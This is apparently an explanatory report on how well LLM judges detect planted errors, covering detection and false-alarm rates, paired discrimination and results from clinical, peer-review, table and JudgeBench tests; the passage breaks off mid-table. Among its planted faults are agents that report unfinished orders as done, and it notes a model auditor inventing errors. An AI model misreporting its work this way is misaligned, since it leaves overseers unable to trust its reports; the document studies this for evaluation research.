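# Do stronger and reasoning-trained judge models notice more errors?

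## What is the error-detection gap, and how is it measured?

A model judge, or judge for short, is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) used to score, compare or check the output of another system. That output may be an essay, an answer to a factual question, a worked solution in mathematics, or the record of what a software agent did on a customer's behalf. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and the name stuck. They wanted model judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, and because most open-ended questions have no single right answer that a simple program could match a reply against.

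Developers now run a model on a set of test prompts and have a judge decide what share of the replies pass, or break a safety policy. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that these shares directly inform decisions about releasing a model. Judges also help to rank models on leaderboards, and some companies use them as gates for agents. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes one such set-up, in which a judge reads a customer's request and the agent's final reply and decides whether the agent handled the case well. In all of these uses, a mistake that the judge misses is counted as good work.

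To measure how often judges miss errors, researchers insert a known mistake into an acceptable output and check whether the judge marks it down. The error-detection gap is how far a judge falls short of an ideal one, which would flag every planted error and no clean outputs. Tests in 2024 found a wide gap. The judges in those tests are now old models, and developers have since built larger ones, trained models to reason at length before they answer, and tried using several judges on the same output.

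Judges mostly work in one of two formats. In single-answer scoring, the judge gives one output a score or a verdict. In pairwise comparison, it sees two outputs and picks the better one or calls a tie. Zheng and colleagues noted early on that each format has a drawback. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, so pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as systems are added. Single-answer scoring requires fewer judgments, but it can miss a subtle difference between two answers, and its scores tend to shift when the judge model changes.

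### Why agreement with people can hide missed errors

The usual argument for trusting judge models is that they agree with people. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 expert votes on chatbot replies and found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans matched one another.

The same paper also reports a much worse result for GPT-4. The researchers took ten maths questions, had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' answers to each, and repeated every comparison with the answers in the opposite order. In 14 of the 20 judgments, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. With so few judgments, the exact rate means little. The two findings are compatible because people voting on which reply is better overall can often decide from relevance, detail and tone without checking the arithmetic, and a judge can match their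 votes without checking it either.

Agreement rates are even more misleading when errors are rare. If 5 answers in 100 contain an error, a judge that approves everything will agree with a human who judges every answer correctly on 95 of them. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance agreement, but Collot and colleagues object that these still measure consistency with another rater rather than accuracy against the truth. If the human and the judge both miss the same wrong date, the agreement figure goes up.

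A judge can score well on answers with known labels and still miss errors. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes controlled changes to a judge's instructions or to the material it evaluates, then runs the judge again. One test used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, gave the right verdict on 96 to 97% of the unmodified items. When a change should have turned a "correct" verdict into an "incorrect" one, the model changed its verdict in only 41 to 55% of cases. Language models wrote and vetted many of these changes, so some of the misses may be due to weak test items, but it would take many weak items to account for the whole difference.

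### The FBI study

Several later planted-error tests build on FBI, from *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers began with 500 prompts covering long-form writing, factual accuracy, instruction following and reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers, and the researchers checked a quarter of them by hand and found them mostly correct. The answers didn't need to be perfect, because the test measures whether a score drops when an answer gets worse.

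Next they prompted GPT-4-Turbo to introduce one kind of error at a time into the answers and explain each change. Human annotators had drawn up the 22 kinds of error from mistakes that language models commonly make. A long-form answer might be given a misspelling ("tocixity"), a factual answer the wrong place name (London instead of Poland), and a reasoning answer an arithmetic error (2 + 3 = 6). An instruction-following answer might be changed to do less than the prompt explicitly asked for, such as giving three lines of verse instead of four.

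GPT-4-Turbo did not always follow instructions, so graduate students compared every damaged answer with its original. They accepted a change as a valid error only if they thought it deserved a lower score. The full set has 2,400 altered answers, of which 1,884 contain planted errors. The other 516 are edits that the students considered harmless and paraphrases that kept all the original facts, so these changes should not lower their scores.

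In single-answer scoring, each judge scored the original and the altered copy separately, and the researchers counted an error as detected if the altered copy got the lower score. The figures below are the percentage of planted errors that judges missed. They were given a plain prompt with no reference answer and had to provide an explanation and a score.

| Judge | Long-form | Factual | Instruction following | Reasoning |
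|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61 | 73 | 54 | 41 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74 | 84 | 75 | 47 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 77 | 87 | 74 | 65 |

The last row differs from the published one, which has 86, 95, 90 and 71. Those percentages seem to use the wrong denominator, since one of the categories behind them has a miss rate of 171%. The raw counts in the paper's appendix give the lower figures shown here. The ranking barely changes. GPT-4-Turbo did best on everything except instruction following, where Gemini beat it by three points.

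GPT-4-Turbo caught 966 of the 1,884 planted errors with this prompt, or 51%. The paper's headline finding, that judges missed more than half of the errors on average, also includes results from weaker judges and prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's detection rate varied widely by type of error. It marked down 82 of 91 answers that had become incoherent, but only 20 of 100 with spelling mistakes.

An unchanged score does not prove that the judge overlooked an error, and a single misspelling arguably doesn't deserve a lower score. The students used their own judgment to decide which errors deserved a penalty, a coarse scale may have no room for a small deduction, and judges sometimes mentioned an error in the explanation without penalising it. These objections are much weaker for wrong facts. GPT-4-Turbo did not penalise 44 of 74 answers with altered numbers, and someone reading only the scores would not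 know that those answers contained errors.

GPT-4-Turbo often failed to prefer the original answer even in the pairwise format, where it saw both versions side by side. Judging each pair in both orders, it failed to do so in 77% of long-form, 46% of factual, 67% of instruction-following and 35% of reasoning cases. When the planted error was a false assumption about what the user wanted, it preferred the damaged answer in 43 of 81 cases.

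### Why the detection rate needs a second number

The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that a judge flags or marks down. One weakness is that a judge can reach 100% by flagging every output.

In practice, some judges that catch nearly all errors also penalize sound answers. When Doddapaneni and colleagues gave the judges the original answer as a reference, Llama-3-70B-Instruct appeared to be the best judge because it gave full marks to 5% or fewer of the damaged answers in every ability. But it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless edits. Mohammadi found a more extreme case using a simulated customer-support desk, where he scripted correct runs and inserted one fault at a time so that he knew exactly which runs were faulty. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, told to check every step, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 of the clean ones.

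The missing number is the false-alarm rate, the share of clean outputs that the judge flags as faulty. Subtracting it gives paired discrimination, written Δ:

$$\Delta = \text{detection rate on faulty copies} - \text{false-alarm rate on their clean originals}$$

A perfect judge has a Δ of 1, and a judge that flags faulty and clean outputs equally often has a Δ of 0, however many errors it appears to catch. Mohammadi's 8B judge had a Δ of −0.012.

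Pairing matters because judges flag some kinds of case more often than others, whether or not anything is wrong. Mohammadi showed a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and tested it on four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. The judge could not have seen these faults, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged their clean originals equally often, so Δ was zero. Controls from a different mix of cases could have made the judge look better or worse than it was.

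Balanced accuracy puts the same information on a more familiar scale. It is the mean of two shares, the faulty outputs that the judge flags and the clean outputs that it leaves alone:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{detection rate} + (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}{2} = \frac{1 + \Delta}{2}$$

Random guessing scores 0.5. The second equality holds when both measures use the same faulty copies and clean originals. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing judges because, unlike ordinary accuracy, it does not depend on how common errors are in the test set.

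Counting how often judges flag clean outputs can reverse their ranking, as an invented example shows. Two judges each look at 100 faulty outputs and the 100 clean originals. Judge A flags 90 of the faulty outputs and 50 of the clean ones. Judge B flags 75 of the faulty outputs and 5 of the clean ones. Judge A has the higher detection rate, 90% to 75%. But Judge B has the higher Δ (0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, compared with 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40) and the higher balanced accuracy (0.85, compared with 0.70).

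Suppose both judges review 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are faulty. Judge A raises 540 flags, but only 90 of them, one in six, point to a real error, so people who check its flags will soon stop trusting them. Judge B raises 120 flags, and 75 of them are correct.

Comparisons between systems suffer too. If a judge has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, and a share *x* of a system's outputs is faulty, then the share the judge reports is

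$$y = d\,x + f\,(1 - x)$$

and a true difference between two systems shrinks by the factor *d* − *f*, as Collot and colleagues show. Take one system that errs 10% of the time and another that errs 20% of the time. Judge A reports 54% and 58%, a difference of four points. Judge B reports 12% and 19%, a difference of seven. Neither judge recovers the true ten points, but B comes a good deal closer.

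The correction may even reverse a comparison in the FBI results. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo did better with a plain prompt than with one that included a grading rubric, detecting 51% of all planted errors against 33%. But with the plain prompt, the judge's score also changed on 29% of the harmless edits, against 4% with the rubric. Subtracting these rates leaves about 0.22 for the plain prompt and 0.29 for the rubric prompt. This is only a rough stand-in for Δ, because the harmless edits are a separate set of items and some of their scores may have gone up. Still, much of the plain prompt's apparent advantage seems to come from scores changing in response to any rewording.

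Δ weighs a miss and a false alarm equally, which would be inappropriate in a hospital. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which uses Δ as its main measure, therefore also separately counts missed errors in the class with the highest potential for harm. A judge can also get credit for flagging a faulty output for an irrelevant reason, so *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) counts a catch only when the judge objects to the fault that the researchers planted.

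### Three ways a judge could improve

A larger or newer model may simply have learned more, and so detect that a date or a formula is wrong. Developers can also train a judge to write out a long chain of reasoning before its verdict, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In that text, the judge can redo a sum or go through a list of requirements one by one. Combining several judges doesn't require a better model, but the judges must make different mistakes, since a vote among three models that all miss the same wrong date will miss it too.

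These are hard to tell apart in practice because a leading model from 2026 has usually had more training of every kind than one from 2024, including training to reason. A gap between the two therefore reveals little about which change caused it. Experiments are more informative when they change one thing and hold the rest fixed, by comparing two sizes from the same model family or one model with its reasoning switched on and off. A further problem with groups of judges is that much of the case for them rests on agreement with people. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) recounts that the panel Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024 tracked human ratings more closely than a single large judge did, at a seventh of the cost. This is a good reason to use a panel for measuring preferences, but it is weak evidence that a panel notices more errors.

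The most direct way to measure progress since 2024 would be to rerun the FBI set with current judges, but nobody appears to have published a rerun with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitutes apply FBI's method to different material. MAWILE, described above, creates its own degraded items. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) uses FBI's reference-based scoring on 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset, with five versions of each answer and six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) as judges.

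Comparing such results with the 2024 figures takes care, because detection rates depend on the source of the errors as well as on the judge. When Hassell and colleagues kept the judges and the list of changes fixed and swapped only the model that wrote the changes, detection rates changed by 7.5 percentage points on average. On the maths problems, GPT-5.6 Luna's detection rate was 41% with one writing model and 55% with another.

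## Do larger and newer models notice more planted errors?

Larger and newer judges usually notice more planted errors, but their detection rates overstate the improvement because some of them also wrongly flag more clean work. The effect of size is easier to isolate than the effect of age, since a researcher can test a larger and a smaller model from one family on the same records. Neda Ghafouri did this in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, using records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system.

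### A clinical test with six judges

Her records came from MedAgentBench, a set of tasks that physicians wrote for agents with access to electronic patient records. In one kind of task, the agent looks up a patient's magnesium level and orders a replacement dose if the level is too low. Two open-weight agents attempted 315 tasks twice each. Ghafouri kept a run only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and stricter rules covering the patient's identity, the required laboratory checks, the dose and the accuracy of any reported value. Where the agents produced too few good runs, mainly for medication orders, she used scripted ones. She ended up with 193 clean records, 137 from agents and 56 from scripts.

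She then made 416 faulty copies, each with a single fault of one of eight kinds. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as a trailing zero on a number. Six open-weight judges assessed every record separately. The results below are for judges that saw the whole record, including the agent's reasoning and the system's responses, and were told to check each step. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

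| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Δ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 0.67 (0.58–0.76) |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 0.81 (0.76–0.87) |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 0.69 (0.63–0.75) |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 0.77 (0.67–0.86) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 0.81 (0.76–0.86) |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 0.73 (0.68–0.79) |

Δ is slightly lower here than the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, probably because a clean record with several faulty copies counts several times in Δ but only once in the false-alarm rate.

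In both families with two sizes, the larger model had the higher Δ. The evidence is stronger for Qwen3, whose two intervals barely touch, than for gpt-oss, whose intervals overlap considerably. But Gemma 3 27B, which Ghafouri doesn't list as a reasoning model, matched Qwen3 32B and scored slightly above a gpt-oss model more than four times its size. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training, did worse than the original. It was the only judge to pass any of the nine records with a tenfold overdose, and it passed four.

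A judge's access to evidence mattered more than its size. When Ghafouri gave the judges the record system's responses as well as the list of the agent's actions, Δ rose by 0.39 on average. Going from Qwen3 8B to Qwen3 32B raised Δ by 0.14.

Some faults were much harder to catch than others. The detection rates in this table are averages over the six judges.

| Fault | What Ghafouri changed | Copies | Detection rate |
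|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | The number stays and its unit changes | 60 | 99% |
| Wrong patient | A look-up or order uses another patient's number | 60 | 98% |
| Wrong code | The code is valid but belongs to another test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% |
| Skipped check | The laboratory look-up required before an order is missing | 38 | 95% |
| Wrong dose | The dose is ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% |
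| False completion | The order is missing, but the agent still reports it as done | 60 | 80% |
| Ignored result | The agent's decision to order or not contradicts the laboratory value | 60 | 78% |
| Misreported value | The agent cites a value that contradicts the record | 60 | 49% |

For wrong patients, doses, units and codes, Δ was between 0.83 and 0.93. For misreported values it was only 0.45, even though the record the judges read contained the correct value. The agent's reasoning seems to be part of the cause, because the judges did better by 0.18 on misreported values when Ghafouri removed it from the record. In some cases a judge noticed the contradiction and passed the record anyway.

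The high detection rate for skipped checks in the table overstates how well the judges tell faulty copies from clean originals. The judges flagged 95% of the faulty copies, but Ghafouri reports a Δ of at most 0.74 for faults of this sort, so they must also have flagged the clean originals at least a fifth of the time.

These were short tasks in a single simulated system, with one fault per record, so the rates may not hold for longer or messier work. The comparison between judges is more reliable because all six read the same records.

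### What a good Δ means when faults are rare

A Δ of 0.81 sounds close to perfect. Yet Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of records were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would point to a real fault. With detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *x* of faulty records, the share of warnings that are real is

$$\frac{d\,x}{d\,x + f\,(1 - x)}$$

If 100 of 10,000 records were faulty, Gemma 3 27B would catch 85 of them and falsely flag about 257 of the 9,900 clean records, or 2.6%. So 85 of its 342 warnings, or 25%, would be real. (The table rounds the false-alarm rate up to 3%, but the published result fits 2.6%, which is 5 of the 193 clean records.) If 5% of the records were faulty, it would raise 425 real warnings and about 247 false ones, so 63% of its warnings would be real.

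The same calculation changes how the gpt-oss pair compares. When 1% of records are faulty, the 120B model catches 96 of the 100 faults but raises nearly 1,400 false warnings, so about one warning in 15 is real. The 20B model catches 71 and raises roughly 100 false warnings, so about four in ten are real. The larger model has the higher Δ, but a hospital with two people to follow up warnings might prefer the smaller one. Because there are 99 clean records for every faulty one, a one-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds 99 times as many warnings as the same rise in the detection rate, which Δ does not account for.

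A fault rate of 1% is realistic if another check has already filtered the work. Among 587 unmodified agent runs that the benchmark's grader accepted, Ghafouri's rule-based checker found a problem in 9, or 1.5%. Across all 1,260 runs, it found problems in 25%. At that rate, more than 90% of Gemma's warnings would be real. A judge that works well on raw output can therefore give too many false warnings when used as a second check.

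*MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests language models on medical physics calculations, includes a similar estimate. If 1% of the calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from seven of the models would be real when those models saw only the final result.

### Noticing more or complaining more

A judge can raise its detection rate either by getting better at telling faulty work from clean work or by requiring less evidence before it flags an error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a single accuracy score cannot separate these two causes, although they call for opposite remedies.

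Signal detection theory, a framework for observers who must decide whether a signal is present, offers a way to pull them apart. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. In the notation used here they are

$$d' = z(d) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(d) + z(f)\bigr)$$

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity *d′* measures how well the judge separates faulty from clean. The criterion *c* measures how reluctant it is to flag anything, with higher values for more reluctant judges.

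For Qwen3, Ghafouri's rounded rates give a *d′* of 2.3 at 8B and 2.9 at 32B. The larger model caught slightly more faults and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. This is a gain in sensitivity, because a change of threshold alone would move both rates in the same direction.

By contrast, *d′* does not improve with size in the gpt-oss models. It is 2.9 for the 20B model and 2.8 for the 120B model, while *c* falls from 0.9 to −0.3. These figures suggest that the larger model catches more faults mainly because it has a lower threshold for reporting a fault.

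Another measure, however, favors the larger gpt-oss model. Ghafouri also used the judges' stated confidence to calculate the paired AUROC, which estimates how often a judge was surer of a fault in the faulty copy than in its clean original. This measure doesn't depend on where a judge sets its threshold, and 0.5 is chance. It was 0.81 for the smaller gpt-oss model and 0.93 for the larger. How much the extra size helped remains unclear, because neither the *d′* nor the AUROC estimate is very secure. The smaller model's *d′* rests on one or two false alarms in 193 clean records, and Ghafouri found that many judges reported their confidence badly.

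*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that comparing two judges at their default thresholds means comparing arbitrary points on two different curves. It recommends asking every judge for a graded verdict and applying one cut-off rule to them all, which works even for commercial models whose internals are hidden. Few of the tests on current models do this, so their rankings partly reflect how readily each model flags errors by default.

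### Extra catches and extra complaints in commercial models

A test of table reading shows the trade-off clearly. In *The false positive problem*, Billa, Hu and Agarwal (2026) gave seven frontier models a picture of a table and a version in HTML, the code behind web pages, and asked whether the two matched. All three work for Reducto, which sells software that turns documents into such code. They generated each picture from its HTML, so any error a model reported in the 538 clean pairs was a false alarm. Another 538 pairs each had one planted error, such as a misspelled cell or a missing column.

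The models differed in how they balanced missed errors against false alarms. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, was fairly conservative and had trouble detecting the planted errors. Google's Gemini suited users who would rather review extra flags than miss an error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the best choice where avoiding false alarms matters most, while GPT-5.6 Sol flagged clean tables more than twice as often as Opus. Sol performed about as well as the older GPT-5.5 at less than half the estimated cost, so the newer model was cheaper but no better at detecting errors.

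Some of the false alarms occurred because models read misspelled words as if they were spelled correctly. For example, one table contained the misspelling "Primany". Five of the seven models, including Opus 4.8, read it as "Primary" and rejected a copy that had reproduced it exactly.

Scientific papers are a harder test because a reviewer has to find the error in many pages of text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked various models to review the papers. These are some of the results.

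| Model | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |

GPT-5.5 caught more planted errors than GPT-5.4, but Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the table, caught fewer than the older Opus 4.6. Litvak warns against reading anything into gaps of a few errors. More clearly, models that made more comments caught more errors. He didn't check whether the other comments were correct, so Opus 4.8 may have noticed fewer errors than Opus 4.6 or just been more selective about which ones it reported.

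In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did include copies without planted errors. They planted 357 errors, from subtle slips to blatant contradictions, in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. False-positive rates stayed below 10% for most systems, so indiscriminate flagging is unlikely to explain the differences.

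But the request explains a good part of these differences. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced the single sentence with 978 lines of instructions on what to check, Gemini's detection rate tripled to 37% and Claude's rose to 53%, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 61%. The gap between best and worst shrank from 49 points to 24 with the same models. Gemini could evidently find many errors that it had not looked for, or had left out, when asked only to write a report.

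The amount of material a model receives at once also affects how many errors it notices. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of planted errors when it received one document at a time and 2.8% when it received a large batch. With large batches, it also reported errors that were in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel".

In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, two very small open-weight reviewers, built on 8B and 14B models and tuned for reviewing papers, found less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, their own field. Training can partly make up for small size. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an 8B model, built to investigate a paper before reviewing it, that caught the planted error in 27% of 115 papers, against 21% for the best of three prompted systems running on a 397B model. The difference was about seven papers, and both systems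 missed most of the errors.

### When the judge has to supply the facts

Stronger models should notice more errors partly because they know more. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this with 490 pairs of answers to medical questions, one correct and one plausible but false. Each judge scored both answers separately against twelve broad criteria, such as medical accuracy. The paired AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct answer got the higher score, with ties counting half. It was 0.58 for Qwen3-14B, 0.65 for Llama3-70B and 0.79 for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

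The models' scores differed more on the falsehoods that the dataset labels as hard. GPT-4.1 scored 0.64 and Llama3-70B scored exactly at chance. Qwen3-14B scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. It gave the false answer the higher score in 47% of these pairs and the correct answer the higher score in only 26%.

Most of the difference between the judges disappeared when the criteria spelled out the relevant facts, and a 14B model did nearly as well as the stronger judge. With these criteria, the three judges scored 0.79, 0.82 and 0.83 over all 490 pairs. The models differ in more than size, but this result fits the idea that the stronger judge was ahead because it knew more medicine.

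Frontier models also perform similarly to one another when they are given the facts. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had a language model change one key fact in the source passages that came with a set of questions. In one example, a 48% rise in basketball attendance became a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered the questions from the altered passages, so the errors appeared in fluent, unedited answers. The same three models judged the answers against the original passages, without being told what had changed.

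On 275 questions that passed every validity check, GPT-5.4 caught 78 to 83% of the planted errors, depending on which model had written the answer. Grok 4.3 caught 78 to 86% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 85 to 91%. Flash is Google's cheaper line, so price didn't predict the ranking here either. The judges usually flagged the right thing: the passage they cited as evidence was one of the altered ones in at least 94% of cases. When an answer gave both the true and the false value, they caught the error only two-thirds of the time.

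False alarms seem to have been rare. According to the automatic labels, the judges wrongly flagged many answers, but a human reviewer checked 25 of these cases and found no clear false alarm. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, real error. Because the sample was small, false alarms could still make up as much as about 12% of such cases.

GPT-4-Turbo missed 54% of the factual errors in the FBI study, while these newer judges missed between 9 and 22%. Better models can explain only part of that improvement, because GPT-4-Turbo had to rely on its memory, whereas the newer judges could compare each answer with a source.

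A second experiment by Farrow and colleagues gave much worse results with equally capable judges. They planted 13 kinds of errors in answers to questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in about 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change a diagnosis or a patient's care. Three models then scored 2,039 pairs of original and damaged answers.

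| Judge | Damaged answer scored lower | Same score | Damaged answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 60% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 52% | 9% | 0.66 |
| GLM 5.2 | 41% | 42% | 17% | 0.62 |

GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, marked down ten percentage points more of the damaged answers than GPT-4.1. But it also reversed the order almost twice as often, giving the damaged answer the higher score, so it was hardly better overall at telling damaged answers from intact ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar gain without the extra reversals, and its advantage over GPT-4.1 is statistically significant.

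The gain was concentrated in certain types of error. For answers that told patients to wait when they needed care, the paired AUROC was 0.69 with GPT-4.1 and 0.85 with Gemini. For unsupported extra diagnoses, it rose from 0.51 to 0.78. For wrong numerical thresholds, such as an incorrect blood-pressure target, all three judges were close to chance, at 0.54 to 0.55. The judges checked one criterion at a time, so an error that no criterion covered could hardly lower an answer's score, regardless of the judge's medical knowledge.

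### How far the evidence reaches

Current models have probably improved more since 2024 than recent detection rates suggest, because researchers now plant harder errors. Litvak discarded his first set of errors as too basic because the models caught nearly all of them. To get a usable test, he had to make the errors subtler, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice. A score of 71 out of 100 on these subtler errors is no worse than a higher score on misspellings and wrong sums.

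The published tests also lag behind the models. The newest judges with planted-error results appear to be from mid-2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Luna's low detection rates in the MAWILE tests show that a recent model can still miss many planted errors. The nearest evidence for the GPT-6 generation concerns naturally occurring failures in code. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol wrongly accepted a median of 40% of failed patches, compared with about 66% for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

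## Why did strong judges score near chance on hard answer pairs, and where do they stand now?

Results from planted-error tests depend partly on who planted the errors. Researchers can avoid this by using mistakes that a model made on its own. They give the judge a right and a wrong answer to a hard question and ask which is better. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 such pairs. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, chose correctly on about half of them. Judges trained to reason at length have since passed 80%, with large gains on logic puzzles and code and a smaller gain on questions that require specialist knowledge. The early scores also understate how well the judges did, because JudgeBench's scoring rule is stricter than the 50% baseline suggests.

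### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

In JudgeBench, one answer in every pair is objectively correct and the other objectively wrong. Tan and colleagues avoided human votes, which can reward a plausible answer over a correct one. In their view, a judge should first ask whether a reply addresses the question, then whether it is correct, and only then whether it is well written. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is wrong but still a better reply than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt an answer.

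Tan and colleagues started from existing sets of hard questions whose answers a program can check. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the program graded the answers. The researchers then dropped every question that GPT-4o had always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each question that remained. Only 347 of 1,400 multiple-choice questions were kept.

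Both answers in each pair come from GPT-4o because, although it would have been simpler to pair answers from different models, that would have given judges shortcuts. A weaker model's mistakes may be easy to spot. Models also differ in style, so a judge could pick the more polished answer without checking either, and judges tend to favour their own writing. GPT-4o's right and wrong answers read alike, and they average 562 and 561 tokens (word fragments) respectively, so judges can't use length to tell them apart. However, the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself to judge, because they come from questions it answered inconsistently.

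| Category | Pairs | Where the questions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | MMLU-Pro, college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects |
| Reasoning | 98 | LiveBench, including logic puzzles solved from a list of clues |
| Mathematics | 56 | LiveBench, mostly competition problems |
| Coding | 42 | LiveCodeBench, problems from programming contests |

Earlier work had suggested that judges would find this material hard. *LiveBench* (2024) called model judges unsuitable for grading competition maths and logic puzzles because a model judge had such high error rates on them.

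Tan and colleagues also had to deal with correct answers that failed the automatic check only because of their formatting. A pair with one of these would contain two correct answers, and a judge could earn credit just by noticing the odd format. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, recheck every answer and removed those on which it disagreed with the automatic check.

### What chance means when both orders count

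Judges often favor whichever answer comes first, so JudgeBench shows them every pair twice, once in each order. A judge gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. If it contradicts itself or calls two ties, the pair counts as wrong.

Tan and colleagues compare the resulting scores with 50%, which they treat as random guessing, but the score for guessing depends on how a judge guesses. A judge that flips a coin for each verdict is right in both orders on a quarter of the pairs (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). One that always picks the first answer scores zero. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, came close to this when given a plain prompt, choosing the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts and scoring 7%. A judge that can't tell which answer is right gets 50% only if it picks the same answer in both orders, for example by always choosing the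 one with more commas.

GPT-4o's scores therefore don't show that it was guessing. With the better of two prompts it scored 56.57%. Tan and colleagues don't convert this into an accuracy per verdict, but a rough conversion is easy. Suppose that each verdict is right with probability *p*, that the two verdicts on a pair are independent, and that there are no ties. Then

$$p^2 = 0.5657, \qquad p \approx 0.75$$

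so GPT-4o would have been right about three times in four.

This estimate is probably too high, because a judge that misreads a proof in one order will often misread it in the other. We can check it against data from Tan and colleagues, who report how often some judges contradicted themselves. A 70B judge from the company Skywork scored 57.43%, almost the same as GPT-4o, and contradicted itself on another 18.29% of pairs. It never called a tie, so it gave one right and one wrong verdict on each of those pairs. Its accuracy per verdict was 57.43 + 18.29/2, or about 67%, while the independence formula would have given 76%.

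Another judge shows a similar difference. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that RewardAnything, an 8B model, was right on 77.1% of JudgeBench pairs when the correct answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders on 62.6%. Its average accuracy per verdict was 71%, while the formula would have given 79%. If GPT-4o was about as consistent as these two judges, its accuracy was closer to two-thirds than to three-quarters, which is poor for a judge but clearly better than guessing.

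The rule also affects comparisons between different types of judges. A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, usually to help train another model. Because it scores each answer separately, the order can't affect its choice, and guessing would earn it 50%. Tan and colleagues found that an 8B reward model from Skywork scored 62.29%, compared with 40.86% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model on which it was based. But Llama scored 58.3% when Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, tested it on JudgeBench with one verdict per pair and some of the positions swapped at random. The two tests may have used different prompts, but much of the 21-point gap seems to come from Llama contradicting itself when the order changed. That is a fault in a judge, but a different one from being unable to recognise a correct answer.

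### Which pairs did reasoning models get right?

Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with two prompts. It scored 50.86% with a plain prompt that asked only for the better answer, and 56.57% with a fuller one that told it to answer the question itself before comparing the two candidates. They then used the fuller prompt with other models, including o1-preview and o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. "High" is o3-mini's setting for the most reasoning. All scores are percentages.

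| Category | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 50.65 | 62.34 | 66.23 | 67.53 |
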